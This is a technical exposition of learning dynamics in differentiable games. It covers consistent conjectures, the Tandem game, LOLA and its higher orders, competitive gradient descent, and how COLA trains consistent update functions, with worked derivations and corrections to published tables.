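Each firm expects that if it expands, its rival will cut back, so both expand. They are right about each other's reactions, yet each earns a third less than it would if both wrongly believed that the other does not react. The LOLA learners in the humility game overshoot in much the same way, but their beliefs are false. The duopoly shows that making those beliefs true does not necessarily remove the harm.

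Although this conjecture costs the firms so much, neither can gain by dropping it alone. Earlier work found that if firms with more profitable conjectures pass them on, and the population of firms is very large, the consistent conjecture survives. Leppänen's formulas give the same result for firms that care only about their own profit. If the firms also care about each other's profit, out of altruism or spite, a different conjecture survives, even though the consistent one stays the same. So even in this small model, a consistent conjecture is the best one to hold only under particular conditions. Nobody seems to have proved a similar link between consistency and the best choice of learning rule.

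Critics of conjectural variations, including Louis Makowski, objected that a reaction takes time, but in the model both firms choose once and simultaneously. Letcher's complaint about the timing in LOLA is essentially the same. It also applies to the consistency equations, because player 1 still differentiates through f₂.

### Quadratic games

Calderone and colleagues extended the theory from two quantities to two vectors of actions, x₁ and x₂. Player 1's cost is

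½ x₁ᵀA₁x₁ + x₂ᵀB₁x₁ + ½ x₂ᵀD₁x₂

plus linear terms, and player 2's has the same form. Player 1 conjectures that x₂ = L₁x₁ + ℓ₁, where L₁ is a matrix of reactions (not a loss) and ℓ₁ is a constant vector. Player 2 has a conjecture with L₂ and ℓ₂. The two conjectures are consistent with each other if

L₂ᵀ(A₁ + B₁ᵀL₁) + B₁ + D₁L₁ = 0

and the same equation holds with the players swapped. These are coupled Riccati equations, matrix equations in which unknown matrices multiply each other. With one action per player and D₁ = D₂ = 0, they reduce to the duopoly equation. A solution also has to pass a second-order test, to make sure that each player is at a minimum of its cost and not a maximum. Calderone and colleagues point out that a solution may not exist.

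They then let the players revise their conjectures repeatedly, each adopting the other's best response to its current conjecture. This resembles moving to higher orders of LOLA. In the duopoly above, firms that start by expecting no reaction revise their conjectures to −0.45, then −0.57, then −0.61, approaching −0.63. The quadratic equation has another solution at about −1.58, but conjectures that start near it move away with repeated revision.

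Calderone and colleagues prove a general version of this. If player 1 has d₁ actions, a solution corresponds to a choice of d₁ eigenvectors of a matrix built from both players' costs. After a small disturbance, revision leads back to the solution only if these eigenvectors belong to the d₁ eigenvalues of largest magnitude. If those eigenvalues are clearly larger than the rest, exactly one solution is stable; otherwise, the conjectures may oscillate forever. Revision converged to the stable solution in each of five random games with 50 actions for one player and 60 for the other. In a smaller example, both players ended up with lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium, the opposite of what happens in the duopoly, so consistency can either help or hurt the players.

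None of these theorems applies directly to learning rules. A conjecture links one player's action to the other's, and each player minimises its cost function completely. An update function links both players' current parameters to a single gradient step, whose size depends on α, which does not appear in the Riccati equations. However, in a quadratic game, a pair of linear update functions also has to satisfy polynomial equations in its coefficients. This similarity makes it unsurprising that the Tandem game has two consistent pairs, but it does not show that higher-order LOLA would converge to either of them, and it is even less informative about games with non-quadratic losses, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

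Chasnov and colleagues tested the equilibrium with people. Twenty participants recruited online each moved a cursor to keep a bar as short as possible. The bar's height showed the participant's loss, which also depended on an action that a machine chose out of sight. The machine began by matching the participant's action. In each of ten rounds, which consisted of two 20-second trials, it shifted its policy slightly to measure how the participant reacted, then switched to the best response to that reaction. The theory predicted that the participants' reaction slope would go from −0.2 to about −0.54 and the machine's from 1 to about 1.35, while the participants' action would go from 0.2 to about 0.28 and the machine's from 0.2 to about 0.37. The slopes moved significantly towards the predicted equilibrium, but the actions did not change significantly. The machine's estimates of the participants'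 reactions did not differ significantly from the predictions in any round, although with 20 people a modest difference would be easy to miss. The experiment is better evidence that people respond sensibly to each policy they face than that two learners will find consistent conjectures by themselves, because Chasnov and colleagues programmed the machine to carry out the revision process that leads to the equilibrium.

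## The Tandem game worked through

According to Letcher's thesis, the harm LOLA learners do each other "stems partly from the assumption that other agents are naive". Willi and colleagues tested the stronger claim that inconsistency is why LOLA leaves stable fixed points (SFPs). A consistent pair tests this directly because it removes the false assumption but keeps the shaping. If the players still leave the SFPs, inconsistency cannot be the whole cause.

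### Two riders facing opposite ways

Letcher and colleagues built the Tandem game to expose the problem. Two riders sit on a tandem facing in opposite directions and push on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x  and  L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

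Each player's own gradient is 2(x + y − 1), so the fixed points are the points on the line x + y = 1. Every entry of the matrix H is 2, so vᵀHv = 2(v₁ + v₂)², which is never negative. Every point on the line is therefore an SFP.

The two losses add up to 2s² − 2s, which is 0 at every SFP. The sum is lowest at s = 0.5, where it equals −0.5, but neither player would stay there, because each could lower its own loss by pushing harder. Above s = 1, the sum rises quickly.

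The humility game from Letcher's thesis is the Tandem game in different units. To convert it, we measure its parameters in tens, divide its losses by 50 and halve the look-ahead rate α.

### Why LOLA players push on

At an SFP, a LOLA player 1 correctly predicts that a naive player 2 would not move, but it also accounts for how player 2's step would change if x were a little larger. The naive step is −2α(s − 1), so each extra unit of x would lower it by 2α. Player 1 would gain from that, because L₁ falls by 2 for each unit that y falls. The shaping term therefore raises x by 4α². Player 2's shaping term raises y by the same amount, so s rises above 1. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant, because each player acts as if the other will give way.

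Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, explain the same behaviour using the Stackelberg leader, a player that commits first and expects the other player to observe the commitment and make its best reply. They show that replacing both the leader's choice and the follower's reply with single gradient steps gives exact LOLA, so two LOLA players resemble two leaders with no follower.

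In the Tandem game, the best reply to x is y = 1 − x, which would give the leader a loss of 1 − 2x. A leader would therefore increase x without limit, so Levi and colleagues restrict both parameters to between −2 and 3. If both players lead, each chooses 3, expecting a loss of −5 but getting a loss of 30. Levi and colleagues call the difference of 35 the arrogance penalty.

They also tried players that minimise the larger of the two losses while still expecting a best reply. When two such players meet, neither loses anything. When a leader meets one, the leader loses 6.24 and the other player loses 11.24. A player therefore does better by giving up the selfish objective, whichever of the two objectives its partner has, but only if the partner does not yield. Letcher and colleagues' remedy, stable opponent shaping (SOS), keeps the SFPs by scaling down the shaping term near them. In *Learning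 in two-player games between transparent opponents*, however, a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner in this game, which makes the choice between the two rules a prisoner's dilemma.

### One application of the LOLA operator

Willi and colleagues give two consistent pairs for the Tandem game and prove that higher-order LOLA diverges at α = 1. A short calculation connects these results and shows what happens at other values of α.

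Suppose both players use the same update, and that it depends only on s:

f₁ = f₂ = as + c.

Naive learning has this form, with a = −2α and c = 2α. Write u = 1 + a. If player 1 expects the step f₂, it expects the sum to become us + c, so its shaping response is

−α ∇₁ [ (us + c)² − 2x ] = −2α [ u(us + c) − 1 ] = −2αu²s + 2α(1 − uc).

The response has the same form as the update it responds to. One application of the LOLA operator Ψ therefore just changes two numbers:

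u → 1 − 2αu²  and  c → 2α(1 − uc).

The sequence starts from a predicted step of zero, where u = 1 and c = 0. The first application gives naive learning, the second gives LOLA, and each further application raises the order by one.

In a consistent pair the numbers no longer change. This requires 2αu² + u − 1 = 0, which has the solutions

u = (−1 ± √(1 + 8α)) / (4α),  with c = 2α / (1 + 2αu).

These are the two linear pairs that Willi and colleagues found. At α = 1, the plus sign gives the update −½(s − 2) and the minus sign gives −2(s + 1).

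The players converge with one pair and diverge with the other. Both players move by as + c, so s changes by 2(as + c), and its distance from the resting point is multiplied by 1 + 2a = 2u − 1 at each step. With the plus sign, u lies between 0 and 1 for every positive α, so the players always converge. With the minus sign, u is negative, so each step takes s to the other side of the resting point and further away from it. Two players can therefore predict each other perfectly while their parameters diverge.

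### Where higher-order LOLA stops converging

Higher-order LOLA converges to the plus-sign pair if the changes to u shrink to zero. Near that solution, each further order multiplies the remaining error in u by 1 − √(1 + 8α), which has absolute value below 1 only when α is below 3/8. The number c then converges too, because its own factor is half as large. Above 3/8 the sequence doesn't converge, except at isolated rates such as α ≈ 0.772, where an early order gives exactly the limiting value of u.

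At α = 0.5, naive learners each take the step 1 − s. First-order LOLA players each take the step +1 whatever the value of s, so s grows by 2 at every update without limit. Second-order players each take the step −s, so s changes sign at every update. Higher orders alternate between these last two steps, with order 3 repeating order 1, order 4 repeating order 2, and so on.

At α = 1, the step of order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s), the formula that Willi and colleagues use in their proof. The s term is −2s at every order, while the constant part, 2ⁿ⁺² − 2, roughly doubles with each order.

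The consistency loss is the squared gap between an update and the shaping response to it. Their measurements of this loss fit a threshold of 3/8. At α = 0.3, the loss fell from 2.61 for LOLA to 0.66 at order 6. At α = 0.5, it stayed between 12 and 14.1, as expected if the same two steps keep alternating. At α = 1, it rose from 128 to 131,072, matching the formula exactly.

### Where the players come to rest

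Players stop where as + c = 0. For LOLA this gives

s = (1 − 2α + 4α²) / (1 − 2α)²,

the same expression as in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. For the convergent consistent pair it simplifies to

s = 1/u = (1 + √(1 + 8α)) / 2.

Both are above 1 whenever α is positive (LOLA has no resting point at α = 0.5), so neither kind of player stays at an SFP. The table gives the resting sum s and the two players' summed loss:

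| Look-ahead rate α | LOLA: s | LOLA: summed loss | Consistent pair: s | Consistent pair: summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.021 | 0.043 | 1.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 4.75 | 35.6 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | never rests | – | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 1 | diverges | – | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Consistency helps more at higher rates. It removes about half of the loss at α = 0.1 and about 97 per cent at α = 0.3. At α = 0.5 and α = 1, it lets the players settle, which LOLA players cannot do.

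The consistent pair's summed loss is exactly 4α, while LOLA's is about 4α + 24α² when α is small. Consistency therefore removes about 24α², which shrinks faster than the remaining 4α as α approaches zero. The remaining loss also explains why second-order learners in Letcher's humility game still lost about 2.4 each. Their look-ahead rate of 0.05 corresponds to α = 0.025 in the Tandem game, where the consistent pair's summed loss is 0.1, or 2.5 per player in the humility game's units.

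Consistent players do better because they estimate more accurately how much the other player will yield. At α = 0.1, a LOLA player expects each extra unit of its own push to lower the other's step by 0.2, but the other LOLA player lowers it by only 0.128. In the consistent pair, each player expects a reduction of 0.146 and gets it. At α = 0.3, the LOLA player expects 0.6 and gets 0.096, while a consistent player expects and gets 0.297. Consistent players push less than LOLA players because they expect less yielding, though they still expect some.

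The Taylor approximation makes little difference. Taylor LOLA rests at (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). Over 300 runs at α = 0.1, Letcher and colleagues measured an average loss of 4/9 per player, or 0.89 in total. The Taylor calculation has one consistent pair of the form as + c, which rests at (1 + 4α)/(1 + 2α). At α = 0.1 this is again 1.17, with a total loss of 0.39.

More accurate predictions do not steadily improve the outcome either. These are the resting points on the way from LOLA to the consistent pair:

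| Order of both players | α = 0.1: s | α = 0.1: summed loss | α = 0.3: s | α = 0.3: summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (LOLA) | 1.31 | 0.82 | 4.75 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.72 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 3.16 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.29 |
| Consistent pair | 1.17 | 0.40 | 1.42 | 1.20 |

Second-order players do better than the consistent pair at both rates, and at α = 0.3 they also do better than players at an SFP. Each wrongly expects the other to push as hard as a LOLA player, and so holds back.

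The consistent pair's behaviour for large α matches the theory of consistent conjectures. Calderone and colleagues liken an equilibrium in conjectures to a double-sided Stackelberg equilibrium. In the Tandem game, their consistency equation requires at least one player to expect the other to lower its parameter by one unit for every unit the player adds to its own. That player would keep raising its parameter because it would expect s to stay the same, so the game has no consistent equilibrium of this kind. In the consistent pair of update functions, the response each player expects also approaches this one-for-one reduction as α grows, and the value of s at the resting point grows without limit.

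### Lopsided consistent pairs

The two solutions that Willi and colleagues give are not the only linear ones. When higher-order LOLA alternates between two steps, each step is the shaping response to the other. Giving one step to each player therefore makes a consistent pair. At α = 0.5 this pair is

f₁ = −s  and  f₂ = 1.

If player 1 expects y to rise by 1, it changes x by −½ · [2(s + 1) − 2] = −s. If player 2 expects player 1 to change x by −s, the squared term in its loss becomes zero and only −2y remains, so it raises y by 1.

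These players reach s = 1 after one update. At every later update, player 1 lowers x by 1 and player 2 raises y by 1, so the sum stays at 1. Player 1's loss, 1 − 2x, therefore rises forever while player 2's falls. Player 1 correctly predicts each next step but keeps lowering x because its rule only accounts for that step.

The same construction works at every α above 3/8, the rate at which higher-order LOLA stops converging. Solving for a pair of alternating values of u gives

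u = (1 ± √(8α − 3)) / (4α),

which are real and different only above that rate. In each of these pairs, s settles while one player goes on yielding to the other. So consistency rules out false predictions about the next step, but it does not rule out unlimited exploitation.

### Why consistent players leave the stable fixed points

Willi and colleagues prove that no linear consistent pair in the Tandem game can preserve more than one SFP, at any look-ahead rate. Suppose a pair did preserve two. A linear function of x and y that is zero at two points on the line s = 1 is zero on the whole line, so the updates must be

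f₁ = a(s − 1)  and  f₂ = b(s − 1).

Putting f₂ into player 1's consistency equation gives

a(s − 1) = −2α [ (1 + b)((1 + b)s − b) − 1 ].

Matching the terms in s gives a = −2α(1 + b)², and matching the constants gives a = −2α(1 + b + b²). Both can hold only if b = 0, which means player 2 never moves. Player 1 is then a naive learner. But the shaping response to a naive learner is the LOLA step, which is not zero everywhere, so player 2 would have to move. This contradicts b = 0, so no such pair exists.

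The reason is not specific to linear updates. Take any game and any consistent pair that rests at one of the game's fixed points. Both steps are zero there, so player 1's equation becomes

0 = −α [ ∇₁L₁ + (∇₁f₂)ᵀ ∇₂L₁ ].

Player 1's own gradient ∇₁L₁ is zero at a fixed point, which leaves the condition

(∇₁f₂)ᵀ ∇₂L₁ = 0,

and player 2's equation gives (∇₂f₁)ᵀ ∇₁L₂ = 0 in the same way. Player 1 can rest only if it has nothing to gain from changing player 2's next step. Either player 2's step does not respond to θ₁, or the response makes no difference to L₁.

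The condition always holds in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, because ∇₂L₁ is −∇₂L₂, and ∇₂L₂ is zero at a fixed point. It also holds when both players have the same loss, because ∇₂L₁ then equals ∇₂L₂. Meeting the condition removes the obstacle to staying at a fixed point, but it does not guarantee that every consistent pair will stay there. The consistent pair in the Hamiltonian game, which is zero-sum, does stay at the origin.

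The Tandem game is neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative. At its SFPs, ∇₂L₁ is 2, so player 1 always gains if player 2 eases off. It can rest only if player 2's step does not respond to x at all. For linear updates this is a severe restriction. If f₂ does not depend on x and f₁ does not depend on y, the consistency equations have a solution only at α = 0.5, namely

f₁ = k − x  and  f₂ = 1 − k − y

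for any number k. These players jump straight to the SFP (k, 1 − k) and stay there. At every other look-ahead rate, no linear consistent pair preserves even one SFP.

### What is left of the hypothesis

The strong version of the hypothesis fails because players with no false beliefs about each other's steps still leave the SFPs and end up worse off. Inconsistency alone does not cause the problem either. Two LookAhead players each wrongly treat the other as naive, yet they stay at the SFPs because they do not try to shape each other.

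The results better support Letcher's claim that LOLA's overshoot is partly due to its false model of the opponent. That model makes the overshoot slightly worse at α = 0.01 and enormously worse at α = 0.3. Letcher's other cause, the timing error, remains in consistent pairs and produces the term (∇₁f₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁ that drives them away from the SFPs.

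## Why competitive gradient descent is not the closed-form solution

The consistent pairs of the Tandem game are easy to calculate because its losses are quadratic. Most games have no known formula for their consistent pairs, and computing higher and higher orders of LOLA may never converge. Competitive gradient descent (CGD), a learning rule with an explicit formula, does not solve this problem, although it seemed to when Schäfer and Anandkumar proposed it in 2019, three years before COLA. *Competitive Gradient Descent* stated that expanding the formula as a series gives higher-order LOLA, which Willi and colleagues disproved in 2022.

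### A small game at every step

Gradient descent solves a small problem at each step. It replaces the loss with a linear approximation, adds a penalty of ‖d‖²/(2α) for taking a large step d, and picks the step that minimises the total. If both players in a game do this separately, they are naive learners. Schäfer and Anandkumar objected that a linear approximation has no term in which the players' steps interact, so they added the simplest term that does. Player 1 now chooses d₁ to minimise

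d₁ᵀ∇₁L₁ + d₁ᵀ(∇₁₂L₁)d₂ + d₂ᵀ∇₂L₁ + ‖d₁‖²/(2α),

and player 2 solves the matching problem with L₂. The term d₂ᵀ∇₂L₁ measures how much player 2's step changes player 1's loss. It does not contain d₁, so it has no effect on player 1's choice. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

d₁ = −α [ ∇₁L₁ + (∇₁₂L₁)d₂ ]  and  d₂ = −α [ ∇₂L₂ + (∇₂₁L₂)d₁ ].

A pair of steps that satisfies both equations is a Nash equilibrium of this small game, and CGD uses it as the update. Let Hₒ be the matrix H with the blocks ∇₁₁L₁ and ∇₂₂L₂ replaced by zeros, and let I be the identity matrix. Solving the two equations together gives

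(d₁, d₂) = −α (I + αHₒ)⁻¹ ξ,

where ξ is the vector of the two players' gradients. A computer can solve this linear system without ever writing out the matrix, using only products of second derivatives with vectors.

### The claim about LOLA

When αHₒ is small enough, the inverse has a series expansion:

(I + αHₒ)⁻¹ = I − αHₒ + α²Hₒ² − α³Hₒ³ + …

Keeping only I gives naive learning. Keeping the first two terms gives a rule that Schäfer and Anandkumar call linearised CGD, in which player 1's step is

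−α ∇₁L₁ + α² (∇₁₂L₁) ∇₂L₂.

"Competitive Gradient Descent" interprets the series as levels of reasoning. In linearised CGD, each player responds to an opponent who expects that player to keep its strategy fixed. Each further term adds a level, and the full inverse is the limit. This sounds like higher-order LOLA, and the paper says that linearised CGD "coincides with first order LOLA" and that the series "would recover high order LOLA".

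If they had been right, CGD would have been iLOLA in closed form. It would have been consistent wherever the orders and their derivatives converge, and would have needed only second derivatives. The inverse also exists at almost every look-ahead rate, including rates where the series diverges, so the formula would have been a natural way to extend iLOLA to those rates.

*Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020), which adapted CGD to reinforcement learning in zero-sum games, also identified LOLA with the first two terms of the series. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Competitive Gradient Descent* (2019), two reviewers asked why the method leaves out each player's own second derivatives, since including them would give something close to Newton's method. One of them also noted the link to levels of reasoning, but no reviewer questioned the claim about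 LOLA. The revised paper thanks Letcher for finding an error in a convergence theorem but still contains both statements about LOLA.

Every term in the CGD series consists of first and second derivatives, but second-order LOLA also contains third derivatives. The two therefore can't agree at that order unless the third derivatives vanish or cancel.

### What the series actually recovers

Linearised CGD is LookAhead. In LookAhead, player 1 lowers L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + n₂), as in LOLA, but treats the predicted step n₂ as fixed when differentiating. To first order, this gives the linearised CGD step above. Taylor LOLA has one more term, the shaping term α²(∇₁₂L₂)∇₂L₁.

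Zhang and Lesser introduced LookAhead in 2010, before LOLA, and proved that it converges to Nash equilibria in two-player, two-action games. Letcher and colleagues named it and proved that, for small enough α, it converges locally to stable fixed points (SFPs) in every differentiable game. "Competitive Gradient Descent" missed a distinction that was already in the original LOLA paper. Foerster and colleagues pointed out there that Zhang and Lesser's method only responds to the predicted step, while LOLA is designed to influence it.

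Willi and colleagues extended the result to the whole series. Let f⁽ⁿ⁾ be the pair of steps that LookAhead players take at order n. Each player predicts the other's step from the order below and treats it as fixed, so to first order

f⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = −αξ − αHₒ f⁽ⁿ⁾.

Order 0 is −αξ, the first term of CGD's series. Suppose that order n equals the sum of the first n + 1 terms:

f⁽ⁿ⁾ = −α [ I − αHₒ + … + (−αHₒ)ⁿ ] ξ.

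Multiplying this sum by −αHₒ turns each term into the next. Adding −αξ restores the missing first term, which gives the sum of the first n + 2 terms. By induction, the two sequences agree at every order. CGD is therefore infinite-order LookAhead when the series converges.

A LookAhead player predicts where the other player will be and adjusts to that. A LOLA player also predicts how its own parameters will affect the other player's move, and uses that influence. A driver who brakes because another car is about to pull out is looking ahead, while one who speeds up so that the other car will wait is shaping. Mathematically, the difference comes from the term d₂ᵀ∇₂L₁. This term drops out of CGD because player 1 cannot change d₂ within the small game. LOLA replaces d₂ with n₂(θ₁, θ₂), which depends on θ₁, so differentiating the term produces the shaping term.

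### Putting CGD into the consistency equation

The Tandem game, with losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, shows that CGD does not reach a consistent pair by some other route either. Write s for x + y. Both CGD players take the step

f₁ = f₂ = −2α(s − 1) / (1 + 2α).

For the pair to be consistent, f₁ would have to equal player 1's shaping response to f₂, which is

−2α [ (1 + ∂f₂/∂x)(s + f₂) − 1 ].

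Here 1 + ∂f₂/∂x is 1/(1 + 2α), and s + f₂ is (s + 2α)/(1 + 2α). Substituting these, the response comes to

f₁ + 4α²(x + y + 2α) / (1 + 2α)².

The leftover term is zero only on the line x + y = −2α, so CGD is inconsistent almost everywhere in this game. This term is what player 1 would add if it accounted for how f₂ depends on x. At an SFP, where s = 1, it equals 4α²/(1 + 2α), or about 0.033 at α = 0.1. CGD players stay at the SFP, but a player trying to shape a CGD opponent would increase x by this amount.

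Willi and colleagues turned this into a proof by contradiction. In the Tandem game, the series and its derivatives converge when α is below 1/2. If its partial sums were the orders of LOLA, their limit would be iLOLA and would have to satisfy the consistency equations. They also checked the Taylor version of those equations, because CGD itself comes from an approximation of the losses. CGD fails there too, with a leftover of 4α²(x + y)/(1 + 2α). (The paper prints this denominator squared, which is a slip in the last line of the derivation.)

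Computing the first few orders at α = 0.1 shows the two sequences separating. The table gives each player's step:

| Order | CGD series at s = 1 | Higher-order LOLA at s = 1 | CGD series at s = 2 | Higher-order LOLA at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.160 | −0.088 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.019 | −0.168 | −0.133 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.027 | −0.166 | −0.117 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.025 | −0.167 | −0.121 |

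The sequences also stop converging at different values of α. At α = 0.4, just above its threshold of 3/8, higher-order LOLA ends up alternating between two steps, while the CGD series still converges.

### Zero-sum games

The claim about first-order LOLA is true in one special case, the original LOLA update (which has no middle term) in a zero-sum game. There L₂ = −L₁, and the shaping term becomes

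α² (∇₁₂L₂) ∇₂L₁ = α² (−∇₁₂L₁)(−∇₂L₂) = α² (∇₁₂L₁) ∇₂L₂,

which is the middle term. The original LOLA and LookAhead are therefore the same rule in zero-sum games. Schäfer and Anandkumar's side-by-side comparison of update rules covers only zero-sum games, so this may be where the claim came from.

The agreement ends after the first order. In the Hamiltonian game, with losses xy and −xy, a first-order player 1 using the original two-term LOLA changes x by −α(y + αx). If the recursion leaves out the middle term at every order, all higher orders give this same step, because the slope of player 2's predicted step no longer changes. CGD instead gives

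f₁ = −α(y + αx) / (1 + α²)  and  f₂ = α(x − αy) / (1 + α²).

Willi and colleagues remark in their review of earlier work that CGD does address the inconsistency in zero-sum games, though not in general. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition. In the Hamiltonian game, player 1's shaping response to f₂ is

−α (y + f₂ + x ∂f₂/∂x) = −α(y + 2αx) / (1 + α²),

which differs from f₁ by −α²x/(1 + α²). At x = y = 1 and α = 1, CGD changes x by −1, while the shaping response to player 2's rule would change it by −1.5. The problem does not disappear near the equilibrium at the origin either, because the leftover and the steps shrink in proportion.

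CGD does remove a weaker kind of inconsistency. Within the small game, each player's step is the best response to the step the other player actually takes, so neither mispredicts the other's step. But this is true in every game where the CGD update exists, including the Tandem game, so it doesn't explain why the remark is specifically about zero-sum games.

### Stability without cooperation

CGD multiplies the gradient vector ξ by an invertible matrix, so its players stop exactly where both gradients are zero. In the Tandem game they converge to the SFPs from any starting point, because each update multiplies s − 1 by (1 − 2α)/(1 + 2α), which lies between −1 and 1 for every positive α. The exception to invertibility is α = 1/2, where the matrix has no inverse and the small game has many equilibria, but all of them bring s to 1 in one update. Naive learners multiply s − 1 by 1 − 4α and diverge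 when α is above 1/2. In the Hamiltonian game, each CGD update divides the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², the same factor by which naive learning multiplies it.

Schäfer and Anandkumar observed this robustness in experiments. With losses 6xy and −6xy and a step size of 0.2, CGD converged while all the other methods tested diverged, including linearised CGD. They also trained a small generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. CGD approximated a distribution with two peaks at all four step sizes they tried, while the three other methods diverged.

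Schäfer and Anandkumar's convergence theorems for CGD cover only zero-sum games. *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent* (Ma, Letcher and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to any number of players and proves local convergence to SFPs in general-sum games where H is invertible. The paper splits H into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part, which captures the competition between players. The step size must be below 1/(4‖S‖), but the antisymmetric part can be any size. CGD therefore handles strong competition better than sharply curved losses. It diverged, as did every other method Schäfer and Anandkumar tested, on the losses 6(x² − y²) and −6(x² − y²), in which the players do not interact.

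In competitive games, leaving out shaping may not hurt performance much. Prajapat and colleagues trained agents to play a simple form of soccer, and agents trained with their version of CGD beat agents trained with simultaneous gradient steps in 74 per cent of matches. Their version also did better than LOLA.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, however, Willi and colleagues found that CGD ends in mutual defection even at a high look-ahead rate. LookAhead mostly defects too, and adding more levels of prediction does not give a CGD player any incentive to make the other player's next learning step more cooperative. Near mutual defection, both gradients are close to zero, so the CGD players barely move. The same property keeps them at the SFPs of the Tandem game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it leaves them losing 2 units per round instead of the 1 they would lose by cooperating. Ma and colleagues'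 agents also did well in competitive games, but they left open how their method affects the players' joint welfare.

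## How COLA learns consistent update functions

Willi and colleagues have no general formula for a consistent pair of update functions, so they search for a pair numerically. COLA represents each player's update function with a neural network and adjusts both networks until they nearly satisfy the consistency equations. This happens before the players start learning the game.

### The algorithm

Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the weights of the two networks. Each network takes both players' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, as input. The first outputs player 1's step f₁, and the second outputs player 2's step f₂. Training repeats four operations:

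1. Draw a batch of parameter pairs (θ₁, θ₂) uniformly from a chosen region Θ.
2. At each pair, compute both steps and each player's shaping response to the other's network.
3. Measure how far each step is from the corresponding response:

   C₁ = ‖ f₁ + α ∇₁ [ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) ] ‖

   C₂ = ‖ f₂ + α ∇₂ [ L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂) ] ‖

4. Average C₁ + C₂ over the batch and change φ₁ and φ₂ by a gradient step that lowers the average.

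The consistency loss is the average of C₁ + C₂ over the region. When it stops falling, COLA freezes the networks' weights and the players start to learn. From some starting parameters, player 1 repeatedly adds f₁ to θ₁ while player 2 adds f₂ to θ₂. This stage needs no derivatives, because training has already built the game's losses and the look-ahead rate α into the networks. A new game or a new α therefore requires new networks.

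*Meta-Value Learning* (2023) describes COLA as solving an implicit equation, one in which the unknown appears on both sides. Higher-order LOLA tries to solve the same equation by repeated substitution, which can diverge, as it does for z = 1 − 2z. COLA instead minimises the gap between the two sides. In this example, the squared gap is (3z − 1)², and gradient descent on it from z = 0 with a step size of 0.05 gives 0.3, 0.33, 0.333, approaching the solution 1/3.

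The function f₂ appears in C₂ as player 2's step and in C₁ as player 1's prediction of that step, so COLA can lower C₁ and close the gap by changing either player 1's step or the step it responds to. However, gradient descent may stop at a point where the gap is small but not zero.

### Why second derivatives are enough

Player 1's shaping response combines the two gradients of L₁ at (θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) with the factor ∇₁f₂, so it contains only first derivatives of the loss. Training differentiates this response again, with respect to the network weights. Changing φ₂ changes f₂, which moves the point where the gradients of L₁ are taken, so training requires second derivatives of L₁ but not third derivatives.

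COLA and higher-order LOLA differ in how they compute ∇₁f₂, which measures how player 2's step responds to θ₁. In higher-order LOLA, f₂ is built from gradients of the losses, so each order adds a derivative. In COLA, f₂ is a network, and differentiating it with respect to its inputs does not involve the game's losses.

This improves on higher-order LOLA but not on LOLA, which also needs second derivatives. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists the high variance of such derivatives among LOLA's limitations, and COLA would have the same problem if it had to estimate them from sampled play. The sampling noise would also distort COLA's training objective, because the average square of a noisy gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise. Training would therefore favour networks that make the noise small as well as networks that are consistent. Willi and colleagues avoid both problems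 by using only games whose expected losses they can calculate exactly.

### The networks and their training

The networks are very small:

| | Polynomial games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Tandem, Hamiltonian, Balduzzi | Matching pennies, ultimatum, chicken, iterated prisoner's dilemma |
| Hidden layers | One layer of 8 ReLU units | Three layers of 16 tanh units |
| Range of each parameter | −1 to 1 | −7 to 7 |
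| Parameter pairs per batch | 8 | 64 |

For the polynomial games, Willi and colleagues train for 120,000 steps with a falling learning rate and use squared distances in the loss. For matching pennies, they compare a run of 80,000 steps with one of 800. In the non-polynomial games, the parameters are log-odds, and a value of 7 corresponds to a probability of 0.999, so the region covers nearly the whole range of policies. The *Accompanying repository for COLA* is a single notebook.

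Eight units are more than enough for the polynomial games because the known consistent pairs there are linear. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so two units can reproduce a linear function exactly: z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). COLA's consistency loss in the Tandem game is therefore practically zero, below 10⁻¹³ at every look-ahead rate tested. In the other games the consistent functions are curved, so the tanh networks can only approximate them.

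### Reading the loss figures

Some of the paper's tables list squared consistency losses, though their captions describe the entries as logarithms of those losses. In the Tandem game at α = 1, for example, each LOLA player takes the step 6 − 2(x + y), while the correct response to a LOLA player is 14 − 2(x + y). The gap is 8 for each player at every parameter pair, so the squared loss is 8² + 8² = 128, which matches the table's entry for LOLA.

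At other rates, the entries for the Tandem game and matching pennies match the squared gap divided by α², so they measure the error relative to the step size. This makes different rates easier to compare.

Two other details in the tables are wrong:

- In the Tandem game, the losses labelled as third-order LOLA are those of second-order LOLA. At α = 1 the entry is 512, but the third order gives 2,048.
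- In the Hamiltonian game, the entries for rates of 0.1 and above appear to come from the Tandem game. LOLA's loss should be 8α⁴/3, or 0.17 at α = 0.5, but the table has 12.67. The paper's estimate that higher orders stop helping somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 in this game relies on those entries. The correct threshold is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Neither mistake affects the case for COLA, whose losses in both games are close to zero.

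### COLA against higher-order LOLA

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Each player has a single parameter, its log-odds of choosing heads. Willi and colleagues averaged the consistency loss over 1,000 random parameter pairs:

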